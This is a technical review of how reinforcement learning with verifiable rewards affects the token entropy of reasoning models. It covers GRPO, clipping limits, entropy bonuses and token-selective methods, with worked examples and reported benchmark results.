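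The branch still fails on 70 percent of the model's tries, and each failure brings a negative advantage if the rest of the group did about as well as average. In a very large group, a success gets an advantage of +1.99 and a failure gets −0.50. The average is about +0.24 per try, but it takes enough tries for that average to emerge. In ten tries, there is a 38 percent chance of two or fewer successes, which makes the total advantage negative, though only slightly if there are two. Ten tries require about 500 rollouts that reach this position.

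Small groups change these odds a little. If one rollout in a group of eight takes the rare branch and fails, it gets no penalty when the other seven also fail. The branch therefore gets a negative advantage on 55 percent of its tries, a positive one on 30 percent, and no signal on 15 percent.

It takes about 84 tries to distinguish a success rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent by two standard errors. If the model makes the choice once in 50 rollouts, that means 4,200 rollouts through the same position, and few training runs visit one problem that often. Training gathers evidence faster about a habit that recurs across many problems, such as stopping to check a sum, because the results from all of them affect the same parameters. Evidence builds up more slowly for a step that is useful in only one kind of problem.

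Smaller updates make it less likely that a few unlucky failures will eliminate the rare branch, because each failure changes the model less and good and bad luck can cancel. But the model can still abandon the rare branch more slowly because it gets less practice at it. Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, 980 take the usual branch and 196 of those succeed, while 20 take the rare branch and 6 succeed. Then 196 of the 202 rewarded rollouts teach the model to carry out the usual branch well. If this raises the usual branch's success rate from 20 to 35 percent while the rare branch stays at 30 percent, the rare branch now has a negative expected advantage, although it might have improved just as much with equal practice.

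A branch can also start out worse because the model is still bad at the steps that follow. A new method might succeed 10 percent of the time now and 60 percent once the model has learned those steps. If the usual branch succeeds 20 percent of the time, GRPO on average makes the new method less likely, and larger groups make it do so more reliably.

Most suppression of rare tokens is probably still desirable. Many are mistakes, such as a wrong digit or a stray symbol, and a token that leads to a correct answer 5 percent of the time should become rarer if an alternative does so 20 percent of the time. The update treats a mistake the same way as a useful choice that happened to fail, because in both cases it receives only a failed rollout containing an improbable token. Protecting every rare token would also preserve the mistakes.

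### Which updates cause the collapse?

In the three-token example, punishing the rare token reduced entropy the most, but such updates are uncommon. Rewarding likely tokens reduces entropy less each time but happens far more often. Hao and colleagues separated the two effects by training on only the successful rollouts or only the failed ones. Entropy collapsed quickly with successes alone but stayed high with failures alone. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

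Policy entropy can hold steady or rise even as a particular useful branch disappears. Most tokens in a failed rollout are likely ones, and lowering the probability of a likely token raises entropy. The same rollout may contain one rare but useful token, whose probability the update reduces to nearly zero.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested their rule by removing selected gradients. In successful rollouts, entropy fell when they kept only the updates that should lower it under the simple version of the rule, and rose when they kept only the others. In failed rollouts the results were reversed, as the rule predicts. This is good evidence that the rule identifies causes of entropy change, because the intervention changed whether entropy rose or fell.

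Cui and colleagues place more emphasis on a few extreme tokens. To score each token, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003 across all tokens but 5.654 among the top 0.02 percent.

Scores that high almost have to come from rare tokens in failed rollouts. The average log-probability is minus the policy entropy, so even a token with probability 1 has a log-probability that exceeds the average by no more than the entropy. At an entropy of 1 nat, four times the starting value in the run by Xu and colleagues, a likely token with the largest possible advantage in a group of eight would score 2.65. At the same entropy, a token with probability 0.001 in a rollout with an advantage of −1 would score about 5.9.

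Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a matching pattern in trained models. The top 1 percent of tokens held 70 to 93 percent of the positive covariance in failed rollouts, but only 5 to 13 percent in successful ones. These ranges exclude one run that failed and one method whose tied values make the cutoff unclear.

However, the score exaggerates the effect of the rarest tokens. In the three-token example, penalizing the token with probability 0.02 gives a higher score than penalizing the one with probability 0.08, but lowers entropy less (0.19 nats compared with 0.25). A few tokens can therefore have most of the extreme scores without causing most of the entropy collapse.

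Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, also affects rare choices. The upper limit restricts a token at 0.02 but not one at 0.90, which can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. The lower limit protects rare tokens from large falls. Jin and colleagues varied both limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Letting probabilities fall further made entropy collapse worse, while letting them rise further, as DAPO does, prevented it. Removing clipping left entropy higher than the standard limits did, which suggests that the upper limit usually harms rare tokens more than the lower limit protects them. But entropy also collapsed when Xu and colleagues trained with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect.

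Tests of the covariance formula seem to conflict. Hao and colleagues compared predicted and actual entropy changes at single tokens in three models. The covariance estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with the actual changes, while their own formula, which includes clipping and the entropy of each position, reached 0.61 to 0.72. Yu and colleagues found that covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases.

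The two tests used different versions of the formula. Yu and colleagues used the changes in score measured between checkpoints, so they tested little more than the softmax algebra. Hao and colleagues inferred those changes from advantages, which is much harder because a rollout's advantage is a noisy estimate of what one token was worth, and tokens the model didn't sample have no advantage estimate.

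### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

Cui and colleagues also report a strikingly simple relation between a model's policy entropy $H$ and its test score $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

They fit the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and type of task. If $a$ were 10 and $b$ were 50, for example, the score would be 22.8 at an entropy of 1 nat, 33.5 at 0.5 nats and 40 at zero. On this view, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, so its score reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ (here 40) when it has no entropy left.

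The curve closely matched mathematics and programming runs for 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

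These are good forecasts, but they don't show that entropy limits the score. In each run, entropy fell and the score rose, both quickly at first and then slowly. Anything else that changed in the same way would predict the score about as well. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but it assumes that the target model earns full reward and that the learning rate follows a particular exponential decay schedule.

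A better test of whether accuracy gains require a loss of entropy is to keep entropy high during training. Jin and colleagues did this with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving until it passed that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

Cui and colleagues got a similar result with their own methods for preventing collapse, which improved scores while keeping entropy up, in one case at more than ten times the baseline's level. They say the relation may not be universal, and that they saw no link between performance and the entropy levels they imposed. The formula is best read as a forecast for a run without such interventions.

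Even without such control, the link between entropy and accuracy depends on the test. Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and correlated entropy with average accuracy during training. The rank correlation was −0.89 on programming problems, +0.42 on the 2024 AIME, near zero on the 2025 AIME and +0.63 on following instructions. They also found that a model trained on about 600 problems scored about as well as one trained on 17,000, although training on fewer problems left models with lower entropy.

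Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded answers by coin flip. Because these rewards are unrelated to a token's probability, the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH500 could improve whether entropy rose or fell. When the researchers trained on harder problems with clipping, accuracy fluctuated without improving. They conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

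The formula fails here because it is a first-order approximation that leaves out clipping, and random rewards also have second-order effects on entropy. For a choice between two tokens, Chen, Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the update, random rewards lower entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below 0.824, and raise it otherwise. Clipping also tends to lower entropy.

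Coin-flip rewards are an unusual setting, and other researchers dispute whether they improve reasoning at all. The experiment rules out a fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy, but it provides much less evidence about whether entropy collapse is harmful when rewards are informative.

### Whose entropy is falling?

Yu and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because policy entropy mixes successful and failed rollouts. If a share $p_+$ of rollouts succeed, and $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the average token entropies of successful and failed ones, then the overall average is

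$$H = p_+ H_+ + (1-p_+)\,H_-$$

Suppose successful rollouts average 0.2 nats of entropy and failed ones 0.4. If learning raises the success rate from 30 to 70 percent, the overall average falls from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, even though neither kind of rollout has become less varied.

Failed rollouts tend to have higher average entropy than successful ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, DAPO and four methods that adjust the updates to individual tokens, and found this difference in all 12 trained models. Hard problems might explain it by producing both more failures and more uncertainty, so the researchers also compared successes and failures on the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions per model. The difference remained in all 12 models, and in 10 of them it was larger than sampling error could easily explain.

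To test whether useful variety survives training, they grouped correct answers with sound reasoning by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, $e^{H_s}$, where $H_s$ is the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. *Retention* is the effective number after training as a percentage of the number before. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, excluding a method whose run broke down.

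| Model | Accuracy with one answer | pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Every method reduced the variety of strategies to some extent. GTPO's entropy was close to zero early in training, yet its accuracy with one answer was about the same as GRPO's. Across both model sizes, the methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. Some of that mismatch may be noise, because each method was run only once and several of the tests are small.

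GTPO had the lowest retention, and the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. The five trained models in the table rank in the same order on retention and pass@64. Across six methods at 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.81. Apart from GTPO, the models differ in pass@64 by only a point or two, so the agreement is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that losing rare strategies reduces a model's success only slightly when it gets one attempt, and more when it gets 64.

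## Why not make the model more random everywhere?

If training removes rare but useful choices, an obvious remedy is to make the model choose more randomly. Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to do this. An *entropy bonus* adds the average token entropy to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{total}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} H_t$$

where $J$ is the ordinary objective, $|o|$ is the length of the answer, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much entropy is worth relative to reward. The other way is to raise the sampling temperature. Temperature affects only how the program draws tokens for the rollouts, while the bonus changes the model's own probabilities.

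Both methods are common in games and robotics, where there are few actions and mistakes do little harm. An Atari game has about ten actions. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random walk among them often leads to another valid state, and that the player can often recover from a bad move. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that simulated walking robots act in three to six dimensions for at most about a thousand steps. A language model picks from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, few of which make sense at any given position, and does so thousands of times per answer.

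### Where the extra entropy goes

A model can raise its entropy by making two plausible tokens more equally likely, or by giving a little probability to each of thousands of implausible ones. The entropy bonus rewards the second far more, since entropy can reach 11.9 nats for a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens.

The entropy bonus favors implausible tokens even for small shifts in probability. Turning an 80–20 choice into an even one moves 30 percentage points of probability and adds 0.19 nats of entropy. If one token has probability 0.999 and a thousand implausible tokens share the rest, raising their combined share from 0.1 to 1 percent moves only 0.9 points but adds 0.11 nats. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) traces this to a logarithmic factor in the entropy gradient, which is largest for the least likely tokens. With a coefficient of 0.05, the bonus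 could push a model to a uniform distribution.

The reward works against this, because implausible tokens tend to cause failures, but it may not be strong enough. Consider one position in isolation, where token $a$ has expected advantage $A_a$. The reward and the bonus balance when, for every pair of tokens,

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{A_a - A_b}{\lambda}$$

A stray token therefore stays a million times less likely than the right token only if it lowers the expected advantage by at least $13.8\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.005 this is 0.069, or a drop of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of success if half the rollouts succeed. The bonus makes any token that does less damage more likely. Many stray words probably do less damage, since a model can often continue as if they weren't there. Each increase in probability is small, but thousands of them add up.

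This calculation leaves out parameters shared between positions. It also assumes that each token's advantage is known exactly, but training provides little evidence about any one rare token. The bonus doesn't depend on that evidence, so it applies at every position, even in zero-signal groups, where there is no reward signal to counteract it.

### How noise adds up over a long answer

If added noise has probability $\varepsilon$ of ruining the answer at each token, the probability that it doesn't ruin an answer of $T$ tokens is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The table shows this probability for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

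| Answer length | Noise at every token | Noise at a fifth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 61% | 90% |
| 3,000 tokens | 5% | 55% |
| 30,000 tokens | about 0% | 0.2% |

This calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a slip, which is too pessimistic. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 34 percent of the continuations that Ko and colleagues started just after a cliff token. If a model recovers from nine slips out of ten, a 3,000-token answer has a 74 percent chance of avoiding an unrecovered slip, even with noise at every token.

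Jiang and colleagues suggest that slips can also make further slips more likely, because one odd token makes the next prediction less certain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005 and saw an *entropy explosion*, an uncontrolled rise in policy entropy, by step 40. Only a small fraction of positions had high entropy before training, but nearly all of them did afterwards, and the answers were mostly meaningless. Earlier slips can't be the whole explanation, though, because the distribution for the first token of the answer had also become almost uniform.

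Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO under different limits on answer length. On mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried reduced it. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, it lowered accuracy from the 64.1% that ordinary training achieved to zero. The survival formula predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not count how many answers failed because of a stray token.

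### Do the training results conflict?

Huang and colleagues, who developed Lp-Reg, report the clearest failures of the entropy bonus. They added a bonus with a coefficient of 0.002 to on-policy GRPO. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 23.32 with the bonus and 48.56 without it. Qwen3-14B averaged 50.40 with it and 57.43 without it.

These are the best scores each run reached, and the researchers stopped runs early once accuracy had fallen by more than 10 percent. The 32B model therefore never scored well at any point in its run. The bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common among low-probability samples. It also produced some uses of "wait" at positions with more than 10 nats of entropy, close to the maximum. Nearly any word can be sampled at such positions, so "wait" is unlikely to start a useful line of reasoning there.

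By contrast, in Skywork AI's *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an entropy bonus improved test results. In their early runs, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher scores. The same coefficient caused the explosion in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it is two and a half times the one that ruined Qwen2.5-32B.

But the results of Skywork's later runs were consistent with the failures. Skywork took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already completed one stage of reinforcement learning and trained it with five different coefficients.

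| Model | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.002 | Average 23.32, against 48.56 without a bonus |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.002 | Average 50.40, against 57.43 without a bonus |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | Average 44.5, against 44.2 without a bonus |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.005 | Entropy explosion by step 40 |
| Skywork, early runs | 0.001 and 0.005 | Higher scores with 0.005 |
| Skywork 7B, second stage | 0.0001 | Entropy collapse |
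| Skywork 7B, second stage | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Entropy explosion, sooner with larger coefficients |

The same company found that a coefficient of 0.005 helped in one setting and ruined the model in another. The choice of training problems alone can change the effect. With a coefficient of 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

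Coefficients from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. In a group with two successes out of eight, this makes the advantages smaller by a factor of 2.3, so the same bonus counts that much more relative to the reward. They also made 16 updates per batch, so their explosion at step 40 came after about 640 updates. Skywork's second-stage runs made two updates per batch, and Huang and colleagues made one.

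Training length matters because the pressure toward entropy collapse changes as the model learns. In Verma's book *What Broke & Why* (2026), runs with a constant bonus either collapsed or exploded, depending on the coefficient. Verma argues that no constant can work, because one that balances the pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. A good result from a short run therefore doesn't show that the same coefficient would be safe in a longer one.

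Skywork adjusted the coefficient during training. It starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below a target of 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. A run with four updates per batch had collapsed without a bonus. This method prevented the collapse and raised test scores. Jin and colleagues had similar success with the bonus they switched on and off.

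The findings therefore conflict much less than they seem to. An entropy bonus can help when it stops a collapse and then switches off, but a constant bonus is risky. Even the adaptive bonus left entropy unstable with four updates per batch, and He and colleagues suspect the reason is that it still rewards entropy over the whole vocabulary. In their experiments, on-policy training avoided premature collapse without any bonus.

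Skywork also compared sampling temperatures during training. Accuracy was lower at first with rollouts at temperature 1.0 than at 0.6, but improved more in the end. This is evidence against making rollouts less random than the model's own probabilities. It doesn't support raising the temperature above 1, which can produce nonsense.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible choices

*Selective entropy regularisation* keeps the entropy bonus but limits where it applies. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that where the bonus applies matters as well as its size.

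The method of Jiang and colleagues, called SIREN, has three parts. At each position, it keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes the entropy of that smaller distribution. It then selects the positions in each answer where this entropy is highest. Finally, instead of rewarding ever more entropy, it penalises the squared distance between the average entropy at the selected positions, $\bar{H}$, and the value $H_0$ it had at the start of training:

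$$L = (\bar{H} - H_0)^2$$

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests. A majority vote takes the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples.

| Training method | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus, coefficient 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without selecting tokens | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without selecting positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
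| SIREN without the entropy target | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Entropy target alone | 52.3 | 43.6 |

The target matters most. Without it, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, so restricting the bonus to selected tokens at selected positions isn't enough to prevent an explosion. One possible reason is that the set of allowed tokens can grow. As the probabilities flatten, it takes more tokens to reach the threshold, so the bonus can spread to tokens that were excluded at first.

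The full method still did better than the target alone, which is evidence that selection helps. But it raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points over training with no bonus. In the majority vote, SIREN beat the next-best method by two problems out of 30 on each AIME set. The researchers also chose which version of each model to evaluate by its accuracy on the test problems, which tends to inflate every method's scores, especially those of methods whose accuracy fluctuates.

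Huang, Lu and colleagues restrict the bonus by token rather than by position. One version of their method applies it to the two most likely tokens, so the set can't grow as the probabilities flatten. Another uses the smallest set whose combined probability reaches 99 percent, and adds nothing when a single token reaches that level. On mathematics, Countdown and a test of helpful and harmless answers, they report better results than with ordinary PPO or a plain bonus.

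### Entropy can explode without a bonus

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy explosion in DAPO when it used its raised upper clipping limit, which is meant to prevent entropy collapse. The entropy of Qwen3-8B rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and erratic after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. Failed rollouts accounted for most of the rise, as one would expect if it came from penalising likely tokens.

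Higher entropy did not keep the model's reasoning varied. Early in training, the high-entropy tokens included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly "so" and "let".

Wu, Huang and colleagues changed which rollouts training penalises. They subtract a quantile of the group's rewards from each reward, instead of the average. With the usual setting, the quantile is 0 when at most 60 percent of the group succeeds and 1 otherwise. If two of eight rollouts solve the divisibility problem, each success gets an advantage of +2.31 and the six failures get zero. If seven of eight succeed, the successes get zero and the one failure gets −3.02.

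On hard problems, this avoids penalizing a rare but useful choice when it happens to fail. About 80 percent of rollouts got zero advantage, and entropy stayed within a stable range. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 39.69 to 48.23 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 32.71 to 34.90 percent on the 2025 AIME. But pass@16 hardly changed on the 2024 AIME (71.23 against 71.63 percent), so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts.

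The right correction depended on whether entropy was rising or falling. With the upper clipping limit at 0.28, entropy tended to explode, and removing the penalties on hard problems gave nearly all the benefit. With the limit at 0.20, entropy tended to collapse, and removing the rewards for success on easy problems helped more.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether rising entropy contributes to failure. The researchers trained two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, on mathematics and on questions about Wikipedia tables and text. They deliberately made training prone to collapse by using very loose clipping, which let a token's probability rise up to tenfold within a batch. In all four combinations of model and data, the reward eventually collapsed, and entropy rose sharply at the same time.

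They then estimated how much each token's update would change entropy, using the same kind of formula as Wang, Xie and colleagues. Removing the updates with a large predicted increase kept entropy under control and training stable in all four settings. When they also removed the updates with a large predicted decrease, the reward collapsed earlier than with no filter at all. For Gemma3 on one set of mathematics problems, it collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500. The second filter removed more updates than the first, so the first can't have worked merely by reducing the number of updates. In one of the four settings, two further runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

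This is good evidence that entropy-raising updates cause this kind of collapse, at least in small models with loose clipping. The training updated only small add-on matrices rather than all the parameters, which may also affect stability.

The filter could hurt exploration. Suppose that in the divisibility problem, the model correctly subtracts 12 only 20 percent of the time and subtracts 6 otherwise. Rewarding the correct step with an advantage of +1 gives a predicted entropy change of +0.35 on the filter's scale. The researchers removed everything above 0.1 or 0.2, so the filter would discard the update that teaches the model to prefer the correct step. They tracked reward and entropy during training, which doesn't show whether the models lost alternative solutions.

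### A different explanation for the 80/20 mask

Wang and colleagues attribute their mask's success to better exploration, since it kept policy entropy higher. YSS and colleagues propose that it helps by limiting entropy growth, and in their runs it kept entropy lower than training on all tokens did. With Qwen3, the mask prevented a complete collapse of the reward. With Gemma3, it limited entropy less effectively, and the reward still fell later in training. Filtering updates by their predicted effect on entropy was more stable than the mask with both models.

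Both observations can be correct, because the unmasked runs failed in different ways. Wang and colleagues used ordinary DAPO clipping limits, while YSS and colleagues chose limits that let entropy explode. The mask may reduce changes in entropy in either direction, but neither study tested this. If the stability explanation is right, the mask works because of the updates it leaves out, so its success is weak evidence about whether high-entropy tokens are decision points.

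### Is a more spread-out base model a better start?

Developers could also add randomness before reinforcement learning begins by pretraining a base model to spread its probabilities more widely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested this by changing how strongly pretraining rewards the correct next token. When the correct token had probability 0.5, one version strengthened the usual update by 14 percent, which led to more peaked predictions. Another weakened it by 18 percent, which led to flatter ones. A third penalised tokens outside the model's top 100.

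They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, trained them on another 100 billion with more reasoning text, and then applied GRPO to mathematics problems. At both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the peaked version beat the flat version throughout reinforcement learning on both average accuracy and pass@64. The flat version started with higher entropy, but its entropy collapsed early in training and its answers became much shorter. The version that penalised unlikely tokens kept its entropy more stable and did especially well at 10 billion parameters.

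The peaked models were also better at knowledge and reasoning tasks before reinforcement learning began, so their advantage may come from being better overall rather than from having less entropy. But their base versions had higher pass@64 on mathematics and programming, so flatter next-token probabilities didn't give better coverage of correct answers.

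## Which methods preserve the useful choices, and how well do they work?

Making a model more random at every token also makes nonsense more likely, so researchers have tried changing training at particular tokens instead. Their methods adjust the KL penalty, the clipping limits, or the credit each token gets, or add a new penalty that protects selected tokens. Most raise test scores, but it is harder to establish that they do so by preserving useful choices, because anything that prevents entropy collapse can also raise scores.

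### Relaxing the KL penalty

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, proposed an early version of the idea. They trained a small language model on a simple arithmetic task and found that certain *critical tokens* strongly affected the final outcome. The KL penalty limits exploration at these tokens as much as anywhere else, so they modified it to favour exploration at the critical tokens. This made training more efficient.

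A uniform KL penalty is larger for reviving a rare choice than for nearly eliminating a common one. Suppose the pretrained model gives a useful token a probability of 0.01 and the only alternative 0.99. Under the usual form of the penalty, making the two equally likely incurs 1.61 nats. If the pretrained model instead finds them equally likely, shifting to 0.01 and 0.99 incurs only 0.64 nats.

This was a small model on an easy task, and many RLVR systems have since dropped the KL penalty. But rare tokens face other obstacles in training.

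### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clipping also limits how quickly rare tokens can become more likely. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DAPO's *clip-higher* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so the rare token can reach 0.0128. The difference compounds over many batches. A token that rose to its limit in every batch would get from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

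Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more likely, which keeps the distribution peaked, while the lower limit mostly stops them from becoming less likely, which keeps it spread out.

The proof covers a single small step and assumes that one token dominates at each position. That assumption usually holds for language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 78 percent of positions had a token with a probability of at least 0.9 before training, and 92 percent did after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

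They also tested each limit separately on a real network by copying a model after its first update, along with its full training state, and changing only the clipping in the second update. With equal limits, the upper one had the larger effect. It reduced average entropy by 0.0016 nats on its own, while the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005.

The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored when Park and colleagues removed one limit at a time during training. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and three runs, shown with the variation between runs.

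| Clipping | Accuracy with one answer | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points and left single-answer accuracy about the same. This fits the idea that the upper limit suppresses alternatives that are useful mainly when the model's first choice fails. In a separate test of 15 combinations of limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to single-answer accuracy.

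Clip-higher doesn't distinguish useful rare tokens from junk, since it lets the probability of any rare token in a successful rollout rise further. Wu, Huang and colleagues were using this setting when they observed the entropy explosion in DAPO. Like any clipping limit, it has no effect when training makes only one update per batch. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under clip-higher. The extra updates raised rewards on the training problems, but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one point and reduced pass@64.

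### Limiting updates by covariance

Cui and colleagues select tokens by the covariance score described earlier, which is high when a likely token is rewarded or an unlikely one is penalized. Their Clip-Cov method blocks the updates from a few high-scoring tokens. KL-Cov keeps the updates but adds a KL penalty at the highest-scoring tokens, which limits how much the model can change there. The most extreme scores come from rare tokens in failed rollouts, so KL-Cov mainly makes it harder for a few failures to eliminate a rare token.

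Neither method tests whether the rare token was useful. It is also possible to prevent entropy collapse without using covariance. Jin and colleagues controlled entropy by adjusting the weight of all tokens with positive advantages, and their models got competitive test scores. The success of KL-Cov is therefore weak evidence that covariance identifies the right tokens.

A later paper, *Taming Extreme Tokens* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, replaces the fixed cutoff with a bell-shaped weighting function. The function shrinks updates more as their covariance becomes more extreme, so there is no threshold to tune.

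### Changing how much credit each token gets

Several methods replace GRPO's uniform advantage with one that varies from token to token. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) adds an entropy-based term to the advantage. Because training treats the advantage as a fixed number, this term strengthens whichever token the model sampled at an uncertain position, whereas an entropy bonus pushes probability toward every unlikely token there.

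Entropy can be high even when the model has nearly settled on a token, as in the long-tailed example earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore use the *margin* $M = p_1 - p_2$ between the two most likely tokens. Their method, MCPO, turns the margin into a score $h$ that is 0 when $M$ is at least 0.9, 1 when $M$ is at most 0.3, and linear in between. It then gives each token the advantage

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i\,\frac{w_{i,t}}{\text{mean}(w_i)}, \qquad w_{i,t} = 4^{\,\text{sign}(\hat{A}_i)\,h_{i,t}}$$

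so the average over the rollout stays the same. Suppose a successful rollout has three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. Their weights are 1, 2 and 4, and they get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the usual advantage. In a failed rollout the order is reversed, and the closest choice gets the smallest penalty.

MCPO helps with close choices but not with choices that have become rare. If the model subtracts 6 in the divisibility problem with probability 0.99 and 12 with probability 0.01, the margin is 0.98 and the score is 0. When a rollout subtracts 12 and then fails for some other reason, this token gets a larger penalty than average.

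Over five sets of training problems, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 35.95 percent on six mathematics tests with MCPO and 29.40 percent with GRPO, a gain of 6.55 points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.1 to 9.0). At pass@32 the gain reached 13.8 points. The gain was about 12 points on problems that GRPO sometimes solved, but only 2.6 points on those it had never solved in the 16 answers per run used to sort them.

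But MCPO also lengthened the answers from about 1,200 to 3,300 tokens. The gains were largest in the two runs where GRPO's answers were shortest, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding very short answers. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two effects. They also compared MCPO only with plain GRPO, so it isn't known whether the margin works better than entropy.

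ICT, the method in *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), selects positions where the model's predictions are unusual. It averages the next-token probabilities at position $t$ over all rollouts in the group, then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each rollout's own probabilities at that position are from the average. Only the 10 percent of tokens with the largest divergence contribute to the update.

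This comparison makes sense for the first few tokens, but rollouts soon diverge. The 500th token of one rollout may be in the middle of a sum while the 500th of another starts a new sentence. Suppose that in seven of a group's eight rollouts, the model gives all its probability to a single next token, which is different in each rollout. The eighth rollout then scores 0.50 out of a possible 0.69, whether the model gives all its probability to yet another token or splits it evenly between two new ones. The score can therefore be high simply because the rollouts are at different points in their reasoning.

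On Qwen2.5-7B, ICT averaged 42.99 percent over seven tests with one answer, against 39.40 percent for GRPO. At pass@4, the averages were 58.37 and 53.16 percent. A test on school arithmetic weakens the claim that the selected tokens are special, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85.31 percent at pass@4 when trained on the top 10 percent of tokens and 85.08 percent when trained on the other 90 percent. The difference was larger with one answer, at 66.23 against 60.62 percent.

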